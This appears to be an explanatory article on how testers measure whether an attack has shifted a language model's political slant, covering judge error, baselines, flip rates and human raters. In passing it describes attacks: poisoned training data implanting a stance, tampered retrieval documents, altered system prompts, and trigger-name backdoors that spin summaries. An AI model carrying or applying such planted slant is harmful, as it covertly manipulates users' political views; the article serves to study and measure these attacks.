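# Measuring whether an attack has shifted a language model's political slant

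## What an attack on a model's political slant is, and why it is hard to score

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a prompt. When people ask it political questions, about taxes, abortion, immigration or an election, its answers can lean toward one side. A slant attack is an attempt to make a model's answers favour a political position the attacker has chosen. The target direction is the side the attacker wants the answers to move toward.

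Testing whether such an attack works is a form of red-teaming. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines the term as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes it as probing the system methodically, as an adversary would. A tester of slant attacks therefore has to play the attacker and then do the harder work of deciding whether the attack succeeded.

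### How testers score an attack that seeks forbidden content

Most red-teaming of language models looks for forbidden content. The tester takes a request the model should refuse, such as one for help building a phishing website, alters it to try to get past the refusal, and checks whether the answer contains the forbidden material. The usual metric is the attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that a judge marks as successful.

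Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, took this number apart. They write the judge as a function J, which takes the request and the response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. J may be a person, a simple text search or another language model. Behind it stands a second function, s, the true criterion: what an expert would decide by applying the written policy. Testers care about s, but they only ever observe J. If α is the true share of successes, the rate that a tester should expect to see is

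expected success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In one of their worked cases, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected rates still come out at 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each.

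So even the ordinary success rate depends on the instrument and on a clear definition of what counts as a violation. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a large comparison of attacks that had reported a success rate above 80% on two OpenAI models for prompts about "political activities". They checked the ten prompts against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly break the rules, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

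Still, forbidden content is easier to test for than political slant in two ways. People can usually agree, at least roughly, on what is forbidden, and a single answer that contains it counts as a finding. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) separates "consentive" risks, where people agree on the definition and the danger, from "dissentive" risks, where they may disagree about both. Political slant is a dissentive risk, and a single leaning answer proves very little, as the next example shows.

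### Answers that lean without breaking a rule

In an invented example, a city raises its minimum wage, and a year later 40,000 workers earn more and the city has 2,000 fewer jobs. Someone asks a model what the increase did. The model could answer that the increase raised pay for 40,000 of the city's lowest earners, though it eliminated about 2,000 jobs. It could also answer that the increase eliminated about 2,000 jobs, though 40,000 workers who kept theirs now earn more.

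Both answers are correct and include both figures, and no content rule forbids either. But most readers would probably consider the first further left than the second.

A stance is the position that a text takes on one question, such as for or against a policy. Neither answer here takes a stance, since neither recommends or opposes the increase, and a tester who looked only for stated positions would mark both as neutral. Slant is broader. It is a lean toward one political side, which can show in a text's stance, framing, emphasis or omissions. Framing is the way a text presents its facts, here by making one figure the main point and putting the other at the end of the sentence. A worldview is a pattern of stances across many questions, so a tester could not infer one from the wage answer alone and would also need answers on taxes, policing, abortion and many other topics. An attack might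 change the wage answer without changing any of those.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, studied this sort of lean in models that nobody had attacked. They describe habits such as selective caveats and uneven scrutiny, which are "individually defensible" but form a pattern "only detectable in aggregate". A slant attack can be hard to detect for the same reason, since each answer may be fluent, accurate and permitted even when the answers as a set lean.

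Attackers can shift a model's political slant in three broad ways. One is through its training data. In a controlled experiment, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, used training data to implant a negative stance toward one public figure in four open models. In the model that shifted most, answers about that person averaged about 2.0 on a five-point sentiment scale, compared with about 3.8 for answers on unrelated topics.

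Attackers can also target the documents that many systems look up before they answer, in a design called retrieval-augmented generation. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether tampering with a few of these documents could turn a system's answers on controversial topics for or against a proposition.

The last route is the prompt, which includes the user's words, any stored information about the user, and the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, saw its answers shift to the right in July 2025, and that one expert traced the shift to a change in the system prompt. Whether an owner's edit to its own product counts as an attack is debatable, but a tester would measure its effect the same way.

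### A goal that takes another model to check

Much of this work builds on a formal idea that predates ChatGPT. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) asked what it would mean for an attacker to put spin on a model that turns one text into another, such as a news summariser. In their scenario, the summaries are normal unless an article mentions a name the attacker has picked. Summaries of those articles are still good, but they also have a slant, such as being positive about whatever the article describes.

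Earlier attacks of this family, known as backdoors, made a model give a wrong output whenever a trigger appeared. Checking those was trivial: the attacker had named the wrong output in advance, so the tester looked for it. A spun summary has no such fixed form. The right positive summary of an article about a strike differs from the right positive summary of an article about a merger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore defined the attacker's goal as a predicate, a yes-or-no test on the output:

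t\* : Y → {0, 1}

Here Y is the set of possible outputs, and t\* returns 1 when an output meets the attacker's objective. They note that computing t\* for a goal such as "positive" takes "an entirely different model", in their case a sentiment classifier. The attack must also leave the main task intact, so that each output is both a sound summary and a positive one. This is possible only when a task has many acceptable outputs. If only one label is correct, any change the attacker makes is an error. Political questions have a very wide range of acceptable answers.

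To test the attack they ran each article three ways: through the altered model without the trigger name, through the altered model with it, and through the original model with it. On a set of BBC news articles, the classifier rated 41.2% of the original model's summaries as positive. With the trigger present, the altered model reached 65.3%; without it, 40.3%. Quality barely moved. A standard score for the overlap in single words with a human-written summary, ROUGE-1, fell from 41.7 to 40.2. (The authors point out that such scores do not measure truthfulness, so "intact" here means intact by the usual yardstick and not necessarily accurate.)

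The untouched model already met the attacker's goal in 41.2% of its summaries, so one positive summary from the altered model doesn't prove that the attack shifted its slant. Only a rise in that percentage across many summaries is evidence of a shift.

The 65.3% is the share of news summaries that a sentiment classifier trained on Yelp reviews labels as positive. The researchers used this classifier both to steer the attack and to count its successes. One of the positive summaries in their published examples reports that "a badass lion" has escaped from a national park, which may or may not be positive. A different classifier would have given a different percentage for the same text.

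The success of a slant attack is defined partly by the instrument that measures it. A tester looking for forbidden content can define success first and then find a good detector, but success in a slant attack has no settled meaning until someone chooses the function that turns an answer into a score. Chen and colleagues define the opinion of an answer as the output of a classification function S, and the attack succeeds when S returns the attacker's chosen side after previously returning something else. They used a large language model as S. Replacing it with a model that classifies hedged answers differently would turn some of the successes into failures, even though the answers stayed the same.

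### The score after the attack minus the score before it

Whatever the instrument, the basic quantity is the same. The tester scores the model's answers to a set of prompts without the attack, which gives the unattacked baseline, then scores the answers to the same prompts with the attack, and subtracts:

shift = d × (score after − score before)

The factor d is +1 if the target direction is at the high end of the scale and −1 if it is at the low end, so a positive shift always means the answers moved in the attacker's direction. Testers then summarise the individual shifts as an average or as a flip rate, which is the share of answers that count as having changed sides.

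In a small example, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023, *Large Language Model Soft Ideologization via AI-Self-Consciousness*) altered GPT-3.5 in two opposite ways, once to favour "Trumpism" and once to disparage it, and scored the sentiment of the answers from −1 to 1. The original model averaged 0.055, the favourable version 0.340 and the hostile version −0.336. The answers therefore shifted by 0.285 and 0.391 in the intended directions. Both attacks worked by this measure, and the hostile one had the larger effect. However, sentiment toward a topic is at best a proxy for political slant, because a gloomy answer and a hostile one can get the same score.

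The sign of a shift matters because answers can move away from the target after an attack, as some did in Chen and colleagues' study. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025), which also concerns retrieved documents, measures the absolute difference in stance, so movement away from the target counts as much as movement toward it. The paper does subtract the variation that appears without an attack, which reduced the measured difference for one of the two models from 0.49 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 2.

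*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) goes further and uses no political scale. Its test collects a model's answers to the same questions at two times, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and checks whether the two batches differ by more than random reshuffling would produce. In the paper's political experiment on GPT-4o, the test detected all 62 altered system prompts and raised one false alarm among 38 unaltered ones. The test shows that the answers changed but not in which direction, so it cannot by itself establish that a slant attack reached its goal.

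Grok shows why the direction of a political shift has to be measured over a whole set of questions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC under the successive system prompts xAI had used. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) relays that by 11 July 2025 more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. A tester who asked only about abortion could have concluded that the changes had moved Grok to the left.

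The measurement taken before an attack needs as much care as the one taken after it. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the model's side in 16.9% of pairs for models with downloadable weights and in 4.2% for closed models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats such measurements as descriptions of behaviour in an interaction, not of a fixed trait. The prompts must therefore be identical before and after the attack, or the tester may attribute to the attack a shift caused by the wording.

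A baseline also guards against seeing an attack where there is none. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The answers were generally factual, but 34.6% of those in Russian cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 4.0% of those in Latvian. The share did not rise before the vote, and the researchers attributed the gap mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources, not to coordinated interference. Even a clean before-and-after difference shows only that the answers changed. Min and colleagues make the same point about their own audit, treating its warnings as a reason for review, not as proof of intent.

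The subtraction does not require a neutral starting point, though researchers dispute whether a score can do without a neutral point altogether. It does require a score, and there are four main views on where the score should come from. One is to have a language model read each answer and rate its stance or slant. Another is to ask human readers, on the view that slant is whatever people of differing politics perceive in the text. A third is to place the model on an ideology scale, a left-right scale that researchers have calibrated with the answers of real voters or legislators. The fourth is to send matched requests from opposing sides and check whether the model treats them alike. Testers can also combine these methods. Phan and colleagues had a language model compare answers to matched requests, and separately placed their models on one axis with American politicians.

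## Scoring stance with a language model as judge

A language model used as a judge, or LLM judge, scores answers on a written scale. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave their judges a policy question, a short factual scenario and a model's answer, and asked them to score the answer from −10 to +10. The instructions reserved scores from −10 to −8 for answers that explicitly prioritized left-leaning values, and scores from +8 to +10 for answers that explicitly prioritized right-leaning values.

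The most obvious argument for using language models as judges is cost, since few research projects could pay people to read as much text as these studies score. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three model judges score about 23,000 open-ended answers, while their three human annotators rated 200. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four model judges rate articles on 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's Grok writes. This took more than 11,000 ratings, and the Grokipedia articles averaged about 6,500 words.

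Judges' scores are also repeatable. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) ran the same judge twice on the same answers in *Poli-Bias*, and the two sets of scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. A tester can rerun the same judge on a new attack months later, if the judge's developer has not withdrawn or changed it.

A judge can also score free-text answers. Multiple-choice questions need no judge, but they don't measure quite the same thing. In the seven models with downloadable weights that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested, multiple-choice and free-text scores on matched questions correlated at only 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of cases. Most people ask chatbots open questions, so a tester who relied on multiple-choice questions could miss a shift that users would see, or find one that they wouldn't.

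### When a judge's errors cancel

A judge with a political lean of its own sounds disqualified from the start. But the score of a slant attack is a difference, and a constant error drops out of a difference:

measured shift = true shift + (judge error after − judge error before)

The true shift here is the one that the tester's chosen standard would give, such as a large panel of careful readers using the same scale. Judge error is the judge's score minus the standard's score, averaged over the answers. Suppose the true average score moves from 0 to +3. If the judge scores every answer two points too far left, it gives −2 before the attack and +1 after it, so the measured shift is still 3. If the judge is accurate before the attack but scores answers two points too far right after it, the measured shift is 5, of which two points are judge error.

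Fu and colleagues explicitly rely on this cancellation. They assume that any systematic judge bias stays roughly stable across conditions, so the differences remain informative even if the absolute scores are off. This is a reasonable starting point, but an attack changes the answers, and a judge's error may depend on the answer being scored.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which scatters scores in no consistent direction, from systematic error, which pushes them the same way each time. In a mean shift over several hundred prompts, random errors largely average out, but systematic errors cancel only if they are the same size in both batches.

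It is not even enough for the judge to be right on average. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) includes a short derivation, written for researchers who replace human participants with language models, that carries over to attacks. Let Z be 1 for an attacked answer and 0 for an unattacked one, with equal numbers of each. The judge scores attacked answers too high by δ/2 on average and unattacked ones too low by δ/2, so its average error over the whole set is zero. The effect that a regression would estimate is

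estimated effect = true effect + Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

where ε is the judge's error on an answer, Cov(Z, ε) measures how closely that error follows the attack, and Var(Z) is the variance of Z. Here the covariance is δ/4 and the variance is 1/4, so the estimate is wrong by the whole of δ. This is the bracket in the first formula again: δ/2 minus −δ/2. A validation that pooled attacked and unattacked answers would pass this judge as unbiased.

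*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug trial in which annotators label adverse events and the drug's true effect on those events is 1.0. An annotator who missed events mainly among treated patients produced an estimate of 0.37. Another, who performed about as well overall but missed events mainly in the control group, produced 1.43. In a test of a slant attack, the attacked answers correspond to the treated patients, so a judge with respectable overall accuracy could make the same attack look weak or strong depending on which answers it mislabels.

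The simulation also included an annotator whose errors were purely random, and the estimate still fell to 0.62. Random error lowered the estimate because the labels were yes-or-no. The same problem arises for a tester who labels each answer "moved" or "did not move" and counts the results.

Then there is the compressed scale. Suppose a judge's score follows the rule

score = a + b × stance

where a is a fixed offset and b is how much the judge stretches or squeezes differences. Subtracting removes a but leaves b, so a judge with b = 0.6 turns a true shift of 5 into a measured shift of 3. The ends of the scale squeeze differences too, since an answer that already scores +8 out of 10 can rise by only 2, however far the attack moves it.

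### How far judges agree about a shift

Fu and colleagues studied whether models adjust their answers to suit the user. They did not study attacks, but their design has the same parts as an attack test: a baseline prompt, an addition to it, and a difference in scores.

They paired each of 450 policy dilemmas with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air-quality standards coincide with a 22% increase in new renewable-energy investments and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. Thirteen models commented on the items in up to 200 words. In the baseline condition, a model saw only the news item. In the other conditions, it also saw a profile of the user's political type, a first-person opinion from the user, or both.

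Three judges scored every answer: gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, Gemma 4 31B from Google and Qwen3.6 27B from Alibaba. The judges received only the dilemma, the news item and the answer, not the user's profile or opinion. The researchers averaged the three scores and subtracted the baseline score.

They then compared the judges using rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put the cases in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For baseline lean, the correlation was at least 0.91 for every pair of judges. For the shift caused by a user's profile, it was at least 0.62 for every pair. For the shift caused by profile and opinion together, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.76. The judges agreed much less about how far answers had shifted than about their baseline lean, and an attack test needs to measure the shift.

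The combined condition moved answers by an average of 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, so small shifts don't explain the drop in agreement. Subtracting scores probably causes part of it, because subtraction removes the large differences between topics that judges easily agree on and keeps the scoring errors from both readings. But agreement would also fall if each judge's error changed with the condition, because the errors would then not cancel. The correlations can't separate these two explanations. Fu and colleagues advise caution about the exact sizes of the shifts and the ranking of models in this condition.

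A worked example from the paper suggests that the judges may also score answers as more extreme than they are. Llama 3.3 70B answered a user with an older, Republican profile who had complained about the air-quality rules. It called the rules "well-intentioned", dwelt on their burden for small businesses and families, and suggested an approach that considers both the environment and local economies. The judges gave this answer an average score of +8.5, in the band for answers that explicitly prioritise right-leaning values. A reader could fairly score it +4. If the judges score most right-leaning answers too far right but score the baseline answers accurately, they exaggerate rightward shifts.

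To compare the judges with people, the researchers had three volunteers from their laboratory rate 100 answers on a seven-point scale. All the answers came from the combined condition, which the researchers chose as a hard test because the judges agreed least there. The average human rating and the average judge score correlated moderately, at 0.626, so a straight-line fit between the two accounts for about 39% of the variation.

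However, a correlation gives little evidence about whether errors cancel. It stays the same if the judge adds five points to every score or doubles every score. All 100 answers came from one condition, so the check could not show whether the judges' error there differed from their error at baseline. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an asymmetric scale.

Their judges also looked for slant that a stance score can miss, such as loaded contrasts, uneven hedging or missing facts. By majority vote, the judges flagged 18% of baseline answers for treating one position as the only defensible one, and 38% of answers when the user stated an opinion. The share flagged for omitting one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28%. Someone testing slant attacks would want flags like these alongside the stance score, but the human ratings covered only stance, so the flags were not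 checked against human judgment.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues got better agreement with a coarser, five-point scale. Their judges were Gemma 3 27B, Cohere's Command A and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Each answer's score was the median of the three judges' scores. On answers from models with downloadable weights, pairs of judges correlated at 0.70 to 0.79. On answers from closed models, the correlations were 0.44 to 0.62, and one pair of judges chose the same category (for, neutral or against) only 39.7% of the time. This is plausibly because closed models hedge more, which makes their stance harder to judge.

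Three members of the research team also rated 200 of the answers. The median human rating correlated with the median judge score at 0.85. The two were within one point in 95% of cases and on the same side in 80.5%. Ratings from pairs of humans correlated at 0.77 on the same answers, so the judges agreed with the human raters about as well as another person would. But all 200 answers came from models with downloadable weights, so the check left out the closed models, on which the judges' scores differed most.

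The best evidence for the cancellation argument comes from a test in which the researchers recalculated the effect of loaded wording and assumptions using one judge at a time. Ten models, two kinds of prompt and three judges gave 60 estimates, all positive and statistically significant. For a given model and kind of prompt, the three judges' estimates differed by a median of 0.19 points and never by more than 0.35. Although the judges often disagreed about individual answers, their estimates always agreed on the direction of the shift and roughly on its size.

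Disagreement between judges matters more when the shift is small. For changes of terminology in GPT-6 Luna's answers, one judge's scores alone showed a shift of 0.53 points, and another's showed 0.26. A tester comparing two weak attacks could rank them differently depending on the judge.

### Why flip rates depend more on the judge

The same answers gave much less stable results when the researchers counted reversals, meaning pairs in which a change of terms moved the model across the neutral midpoint.

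| Scored by | Reversals, models with downloadable weights | Reversals, closed models | On the same side as the human consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of three judges | 9.8% | 1.2% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.4% | 1.2% | 75.5% |
| Command A | 7.8% | 0.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20.5% | 11.3% | 80.9% |

The first two columns of numbers cover only free-text answers. A tester who used Llama 4 Scout as the only judge would report more than twice as many reversals as with either of the other judges, and at least nine times as many for closed models.

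If a judge scores every answer too high or too low by the same amount, the error cancels out of the average shift but can change any flip rate that depends on the scale's midpoint. Suppose one judge scores a pair of answers 2 and 4 on the five-point scale, where 3 is neutral, and another scores the same pair 3 and 5. Both pairs of scores show a shift of two points, but only the first counts as a reversal, because the second never crosses neutral.

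The comparison with human ratings doesn't establish which reversal rate is right. Llama 4 Scout has by far the highest reversal rate, but it also has the highest agreement with people about which side an answer is on, by about a point. Selecting a judge by that agreement would therefore mean using the one whose reversal rate is the outlier.

The comparison of encyclopedias shows similar behaviour on a different task. Vlahos and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to rate each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. All four models gave the same rating in only 24% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, an overall index of agreement, was 0.403, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

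All four judges found Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, including Grok, the model that wrote it. This supports the view that comparisons between sources can hold even when judges disagree about absolute levels of bias. But the size of the gap varied nearly sixfold, from 0.041 points with Grok to 0.239 with Claude. If each judge's error were a fixed offset, all four would have found the same gap. Differences in how strictly the judges used the scale do not explain the variation either, because the gap was 11% of the bias Grok found in Wikipedia and 60% of the bias DeepSeek found there.

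Grok's gap may be small because it is lenient toward its own writing, or just because it distinguishes little between texts. The four judges agree on the direction of the gap, but nobody compared their ratings with human ones, so the study doesn't show which judge has the size right.

### Where judges put zero

An instrument's zero point is the score that represents political neutrality. A test that uses only differences between scores can still work with a misplaced zero if the zero doesn't move and equal score differences represent equal differences in slant on both sides of it, but neither condition is safe to assume.

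Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, tested their judges on texts of known political lean before relying on them. In their benchmark, models act out political role-play scenarios, and judges grade the answers on ten traits such as egalitarianism and respect for tradition. The grades combine into a score from −100 (fully right) to +100 (fully left), while Fu and colleagues use the opposite signs. The researchers chose Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges because these were the rightmost, the leftmost and a relatively central model in early trials.

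The judges scored three control answers. The clearly left-leaning answer averaged +50.1, the clearly right-leaning answer −62.3, and the balanced answer +15.5. The judges easily told the three apart, which is the minimum a tester needs, but they placed the balanced answer left of center.

On these figures, an attack that turned the balanced answer into the left-leaning one would produce a shift of 34.6 points. An attack that turned it into the right-leaning one would produce a shift of 77.8, more than twice as much. Khetan and Khetan read this as judges penalising right-leaning text. They may be right, but three texts are too few to prove it, since the right-leaning control may have been more extreme than the left-leaning one. Either way, a tester who compared a leftward attack with a rightward one on this scale could not assume that the larger shift came from the stronger attack.

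The judges' agreement here does not show that their scores are correct. Their scores for the balanced answer had a standard deviation of 1.59, compared with 7.76 for the left-leaning answer and 10.57 for the right-leaning one. If balanced means zero, they agreed most closely on the answer that they all scored wrongly. Averaging the scores of more judges reduces the errors that differ between judges, but not the errors they share.

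Other evidence puts the middle in a similar place but shows the opposite asymmetry. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, January 2026) reports an audit in which 26 models labelled about 1,000 news articles on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. The models read each article's headline and first paragraph, and the researchers compared the roughly 27,000 labels with ratings from Ground News, which combines the judgments of media monitors. On average the labels were 0.26 points to the left of those ratings, and the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning.

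They also recognised 19.2% of the far-left articles as far left but only about 2% of the far-right articles as far right, and often labelled the far-right articles as moderate. The judges in *PoliticsBench*, by contrast, gave the right-leaning control an especially extreme score. A judge that labels far-right text as moderate would understate the effect of an attack that pushed answers to the far right.

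Some of the judges' apparent errors may be correct readings, because the reference ratings mostly describe the outlet, and a far-right outlet can publish a mild article. The two studies also disagree about which side judges exaggerate. The asymmetry probably depends on the judge, the scale and the kind of text, so a tester has to measure it for the combination in use and can't use a correction from the literature.

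### When an attack changes more than the stance

An attack can make answers longer, angrier or more heavily referenced, and any of these changes could affect a judge's error. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) collects the known biases of LLM judges. They favour longer answers more than people do, and they favour their own outputs. Fake references and rich formatting sway both LLM and human judges. Most of this evidence comes from judges choosing the better of two answers, so applying it to stance is an inference. But a judge could plausibly rate a long, heavily referenced argument for a tax cut as more right-wing than a short one with the same position.

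*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that context and prestige cues also changed the labels that language models assigned, and that these changes were too large and systematic to treat as noise. Such errors can exaggerate or even reverse an effect, whereas random errors usually just obscure it.

In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether surface changes to a text can by themselves produce a lean in a judge's answers, using social stereotypes rather than party politics. Each text discussed two people and a loaded question, such as which of them lacked stamina, and the judge had to say whether the text pointed to one of them or neither. The researchers added typos or informal spelling to 3,822 such texts without changing the content, then asked the same judge again.

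With typos in about 30% of words, the weakest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, changed 240 verdicts from "neither" to one of the two people and only 2 the other way. GPT-5.4 changed 30 and 24, respectively. Informal spelling, which affects a text's tone more than its legibility, changed 10.6% of Llama's verdicts and 1.2% of Gemma 4 12B's. The researchers suggest that a judge has to consider the whole text to reach a neutral verdict, but can pick a side from a single fragment that is still readable.

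If that explanation is right, it would apply to political answers too and would especially distort flip rates. Invented leans that split evenly between left and right would largely cancel in an average shift, but half of them would still count as flips toward the attacker's side. Attacks on slant usually aim for fluent text, so typos may be rare, but a change of register is quite likely, and a small or old judge is a poor choice for measuring an attack that causes one.

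A judge may also respond to who appears in a text rather than how the text treats them. Abboud and colleagues tested this with a benchmark that gives models two copies of the same invented conflict with the countries' roles exchanged. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored how unequally the model treated the countries, then rescored a subset with the country names masked. The masked and unmasked scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.97, barely below the 0.99 from repeating the test. Masking lowered the scores for real countries in conflict or tension by only 0.20 points more than the scores for fictional countries, on a scale from 0 to 15.

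That is good evidence that the names had little effect on this judge's scores. A second judge, GLM-4.7 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored the models 1.52 to 2.17 points higher but ranked them in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.93). The two judges' scores led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. Masking has limits for ordinary political answers. A tester can hide a country's name and leave the legal reasoning intact, but removing every politically revealing word from an answer about abortion may leave no stance to score.

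### Safeguards for a judge-based test

Using several judges from different developers is better than using one, mainly because their disagreements show the tester which results depend on the choice of judge. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) describes a panel of three judges, one each from China, the European Union and the United States. They agreed least about the war between Russia and Ukraine, where the Chinese judge, DeepSeek, deviated most from the other two. None of the three came from a developer whose models were under test. By contrast, two of the three judges that Fu and colleagues used were also among the thirteen models they tested. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, all three judges were also test models.

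The case for balancing a panel with one left-leaning and one right-leaning judge, as Khetan and Khetan did, is less clear. Sakhawat and colleagues found essentially no relation between a model's own economic views and its errors in labelling economic news (a correlation of 0.065). A judge that gives left-leaning answers to a political quiz does not necessarily show a left-leaning bias when it scores other texts. Choosing judges by how they score control texts makes more sense.

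Those controls should include more than one left, one right and one balanced text. Moderate texts on each side would show whether the scale is evenly spaced, and extreme ones would show where it flattens out. The most useful controls for an attack test would be pairs of texts with the same stance, one written like the unattacked answers and the other with the length and tone of the attacked answers. Any difference in score within a pair is judge error, and the average difference estimates the part of the bracket in the first formula that comes from style. Where the test allows it, the tester can also fix the length of answers in advance, as Khetan and Khetan did to keep judges from rewarding longer ones.

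The judge should be blinded to which answers come from the attack. This means mixing attacked and unattacked answers in random order, removing the model's name, and keeping the attacker's prompt or documents out of the judge's instructions. If the judge compares two answers side by side, the order matters too, so Abboud and colleagues had each pair judged twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. Blinding can't remove clues in the answers themselves, which is one reason to use the style controls as well.

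Finally, people should score a sample that includes the attacked answers, because a judge that matches people on ordinary answers may fail on manipulated ones. Including hard cases can also lower measured agreement considerably. In *Poli-Bias*, agreement between Claude and the human annotators on 50 response pairs was 0.50 on weighted kappa, a measure that allows for chance. The researchers had drawn half of the pairs at random and picked the rest for disagreement. On the random half, agreement was 0.69. The tester should report the two kinds of sample separately, since only the random one shows how the judge performs on typical answers, while the disputed one helps identify where it fails.

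People need to score a sample of unattacked answers as well as attacked ones. The tester can then take the average gap between judge and human scores in each batch and subtract the unattacked average from the attacked one, which estimates how much the judge's errors add to or subtract from the measured shift. Suppose that on a scale from −10 to +10 the gap between judge and human has a standard deviation of 3 points, and that people score 100 answers from each batch. The estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, which is precise enough to support a measured shift of 4 points but not one of half a point.

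## Letting human readers decide, and what their disagreement means

Checking an LLM judge against people only makes sense if people's ratings are the better standard. On the second view of scoring, the tester should skip the judge and measure perceived slant, which is the lean that human readers see in a text. To do this, the tester asks people to rate which way the model's answers lean with and without the attack, then compares the average ratings.

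The argument for letting human readers judge slant starts from the fact that slant matters because people read the answers. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, makes this argument most fully in *AI's Political Architecture*. He argues that a question such as whether to keep the death penalty has no ground truth, because people who accept the same facts still weigh the values differently. Somebody therefore has to judge which answers count as slanted. Hall doesn't want developers to leave that judgment to their own models, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done when grading their products. Such a model may share the bias it is meant to detect, its grades often differ from ordinary Americans' perceptions, and the public is unlikely to trust a company that grades its own products.

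The argument seems especially strong for slant attacks. Readers can react to framing and omission, as in the two minimum-wage answers, even without a rubric that anticipates every form they might take. If an attack moves a judge's score by two points but no reader can see a difference, it is hard to say what the attacker has gained. An attacker may prefer a slant that nobody notices, and measuring whether such a slant changes readers' opinions requires a separate test.

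### What 10,007 readers saw in 24 models

Hall tested the idea in 2025 with Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on topics including transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). To keep the test close to real use, they also added some prompts that respondents said they would ask a model. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each, comparing anonymized answers against each other.

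For 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats perceived a milder one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived left slant, four times that of Google's, and readers of both parties ranked xAI's models second. Averaged over all readers, the perceived slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

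The researchers later repeated the exercise with the major models available by late summer 2025. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok scored as the most left-leaning and that only Gemini did not have a noticeable left slant. Republicans again saw the most slant, but even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. Grok's score is compatible with the reports that its answers had moved to the right that July. Those reports compared Grok with its own earlier answers, and a model can move to the right and still be left of what most readers consider neutral.

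The researchers also added an instruction telling the models to be neutral and asked readers about the new answers. This closely resembles an attack test, because a prompt attack also adds an instruction, though with a different aim. Readers found the new answers less slanted, and Harrison reports that they also considered them better and were more willing to trust them. According to the Polarization Research Lab, the drop in perceived slant was particularly clear among Republicans, perhaps because they had seen more slant to begin with.

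So ordinary readers can detect a shift caused by an added instruction. The result doesn't show how well they would detect a subtler one. The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and readers may have responded partly to those words, but an answer can sound balanced and still give one side most of the arguments.

The head-to-head format is useful for attack tests too. A reader who thinks every chatbot is left-wing can still say which of two answers is further left, so personal ideas of neutrality matter less. A tester could pair the model's answer under attack with its answer to the same question without the attack. But real users see one answer at a time, so a side-by-side comparison may reveal differences they would never notice.

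Hall accepts that readers' perceptions are a limited standard. Readers can take a false answer for neutral or a correct one for slanted, and Hall told Harrison that even the tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might come across as bias. The 30 questions mostly avoided this problem because they were about values, but an attack could also change a model's answers about facts. If it makes the model deny a well-established finding that one party dislikes, that party's supporters may rate the false answer as neutral after rating the accurate one as slanted against them, and the test would record an improvement. Testers who rely on readers therefore need to check accuracy separately.

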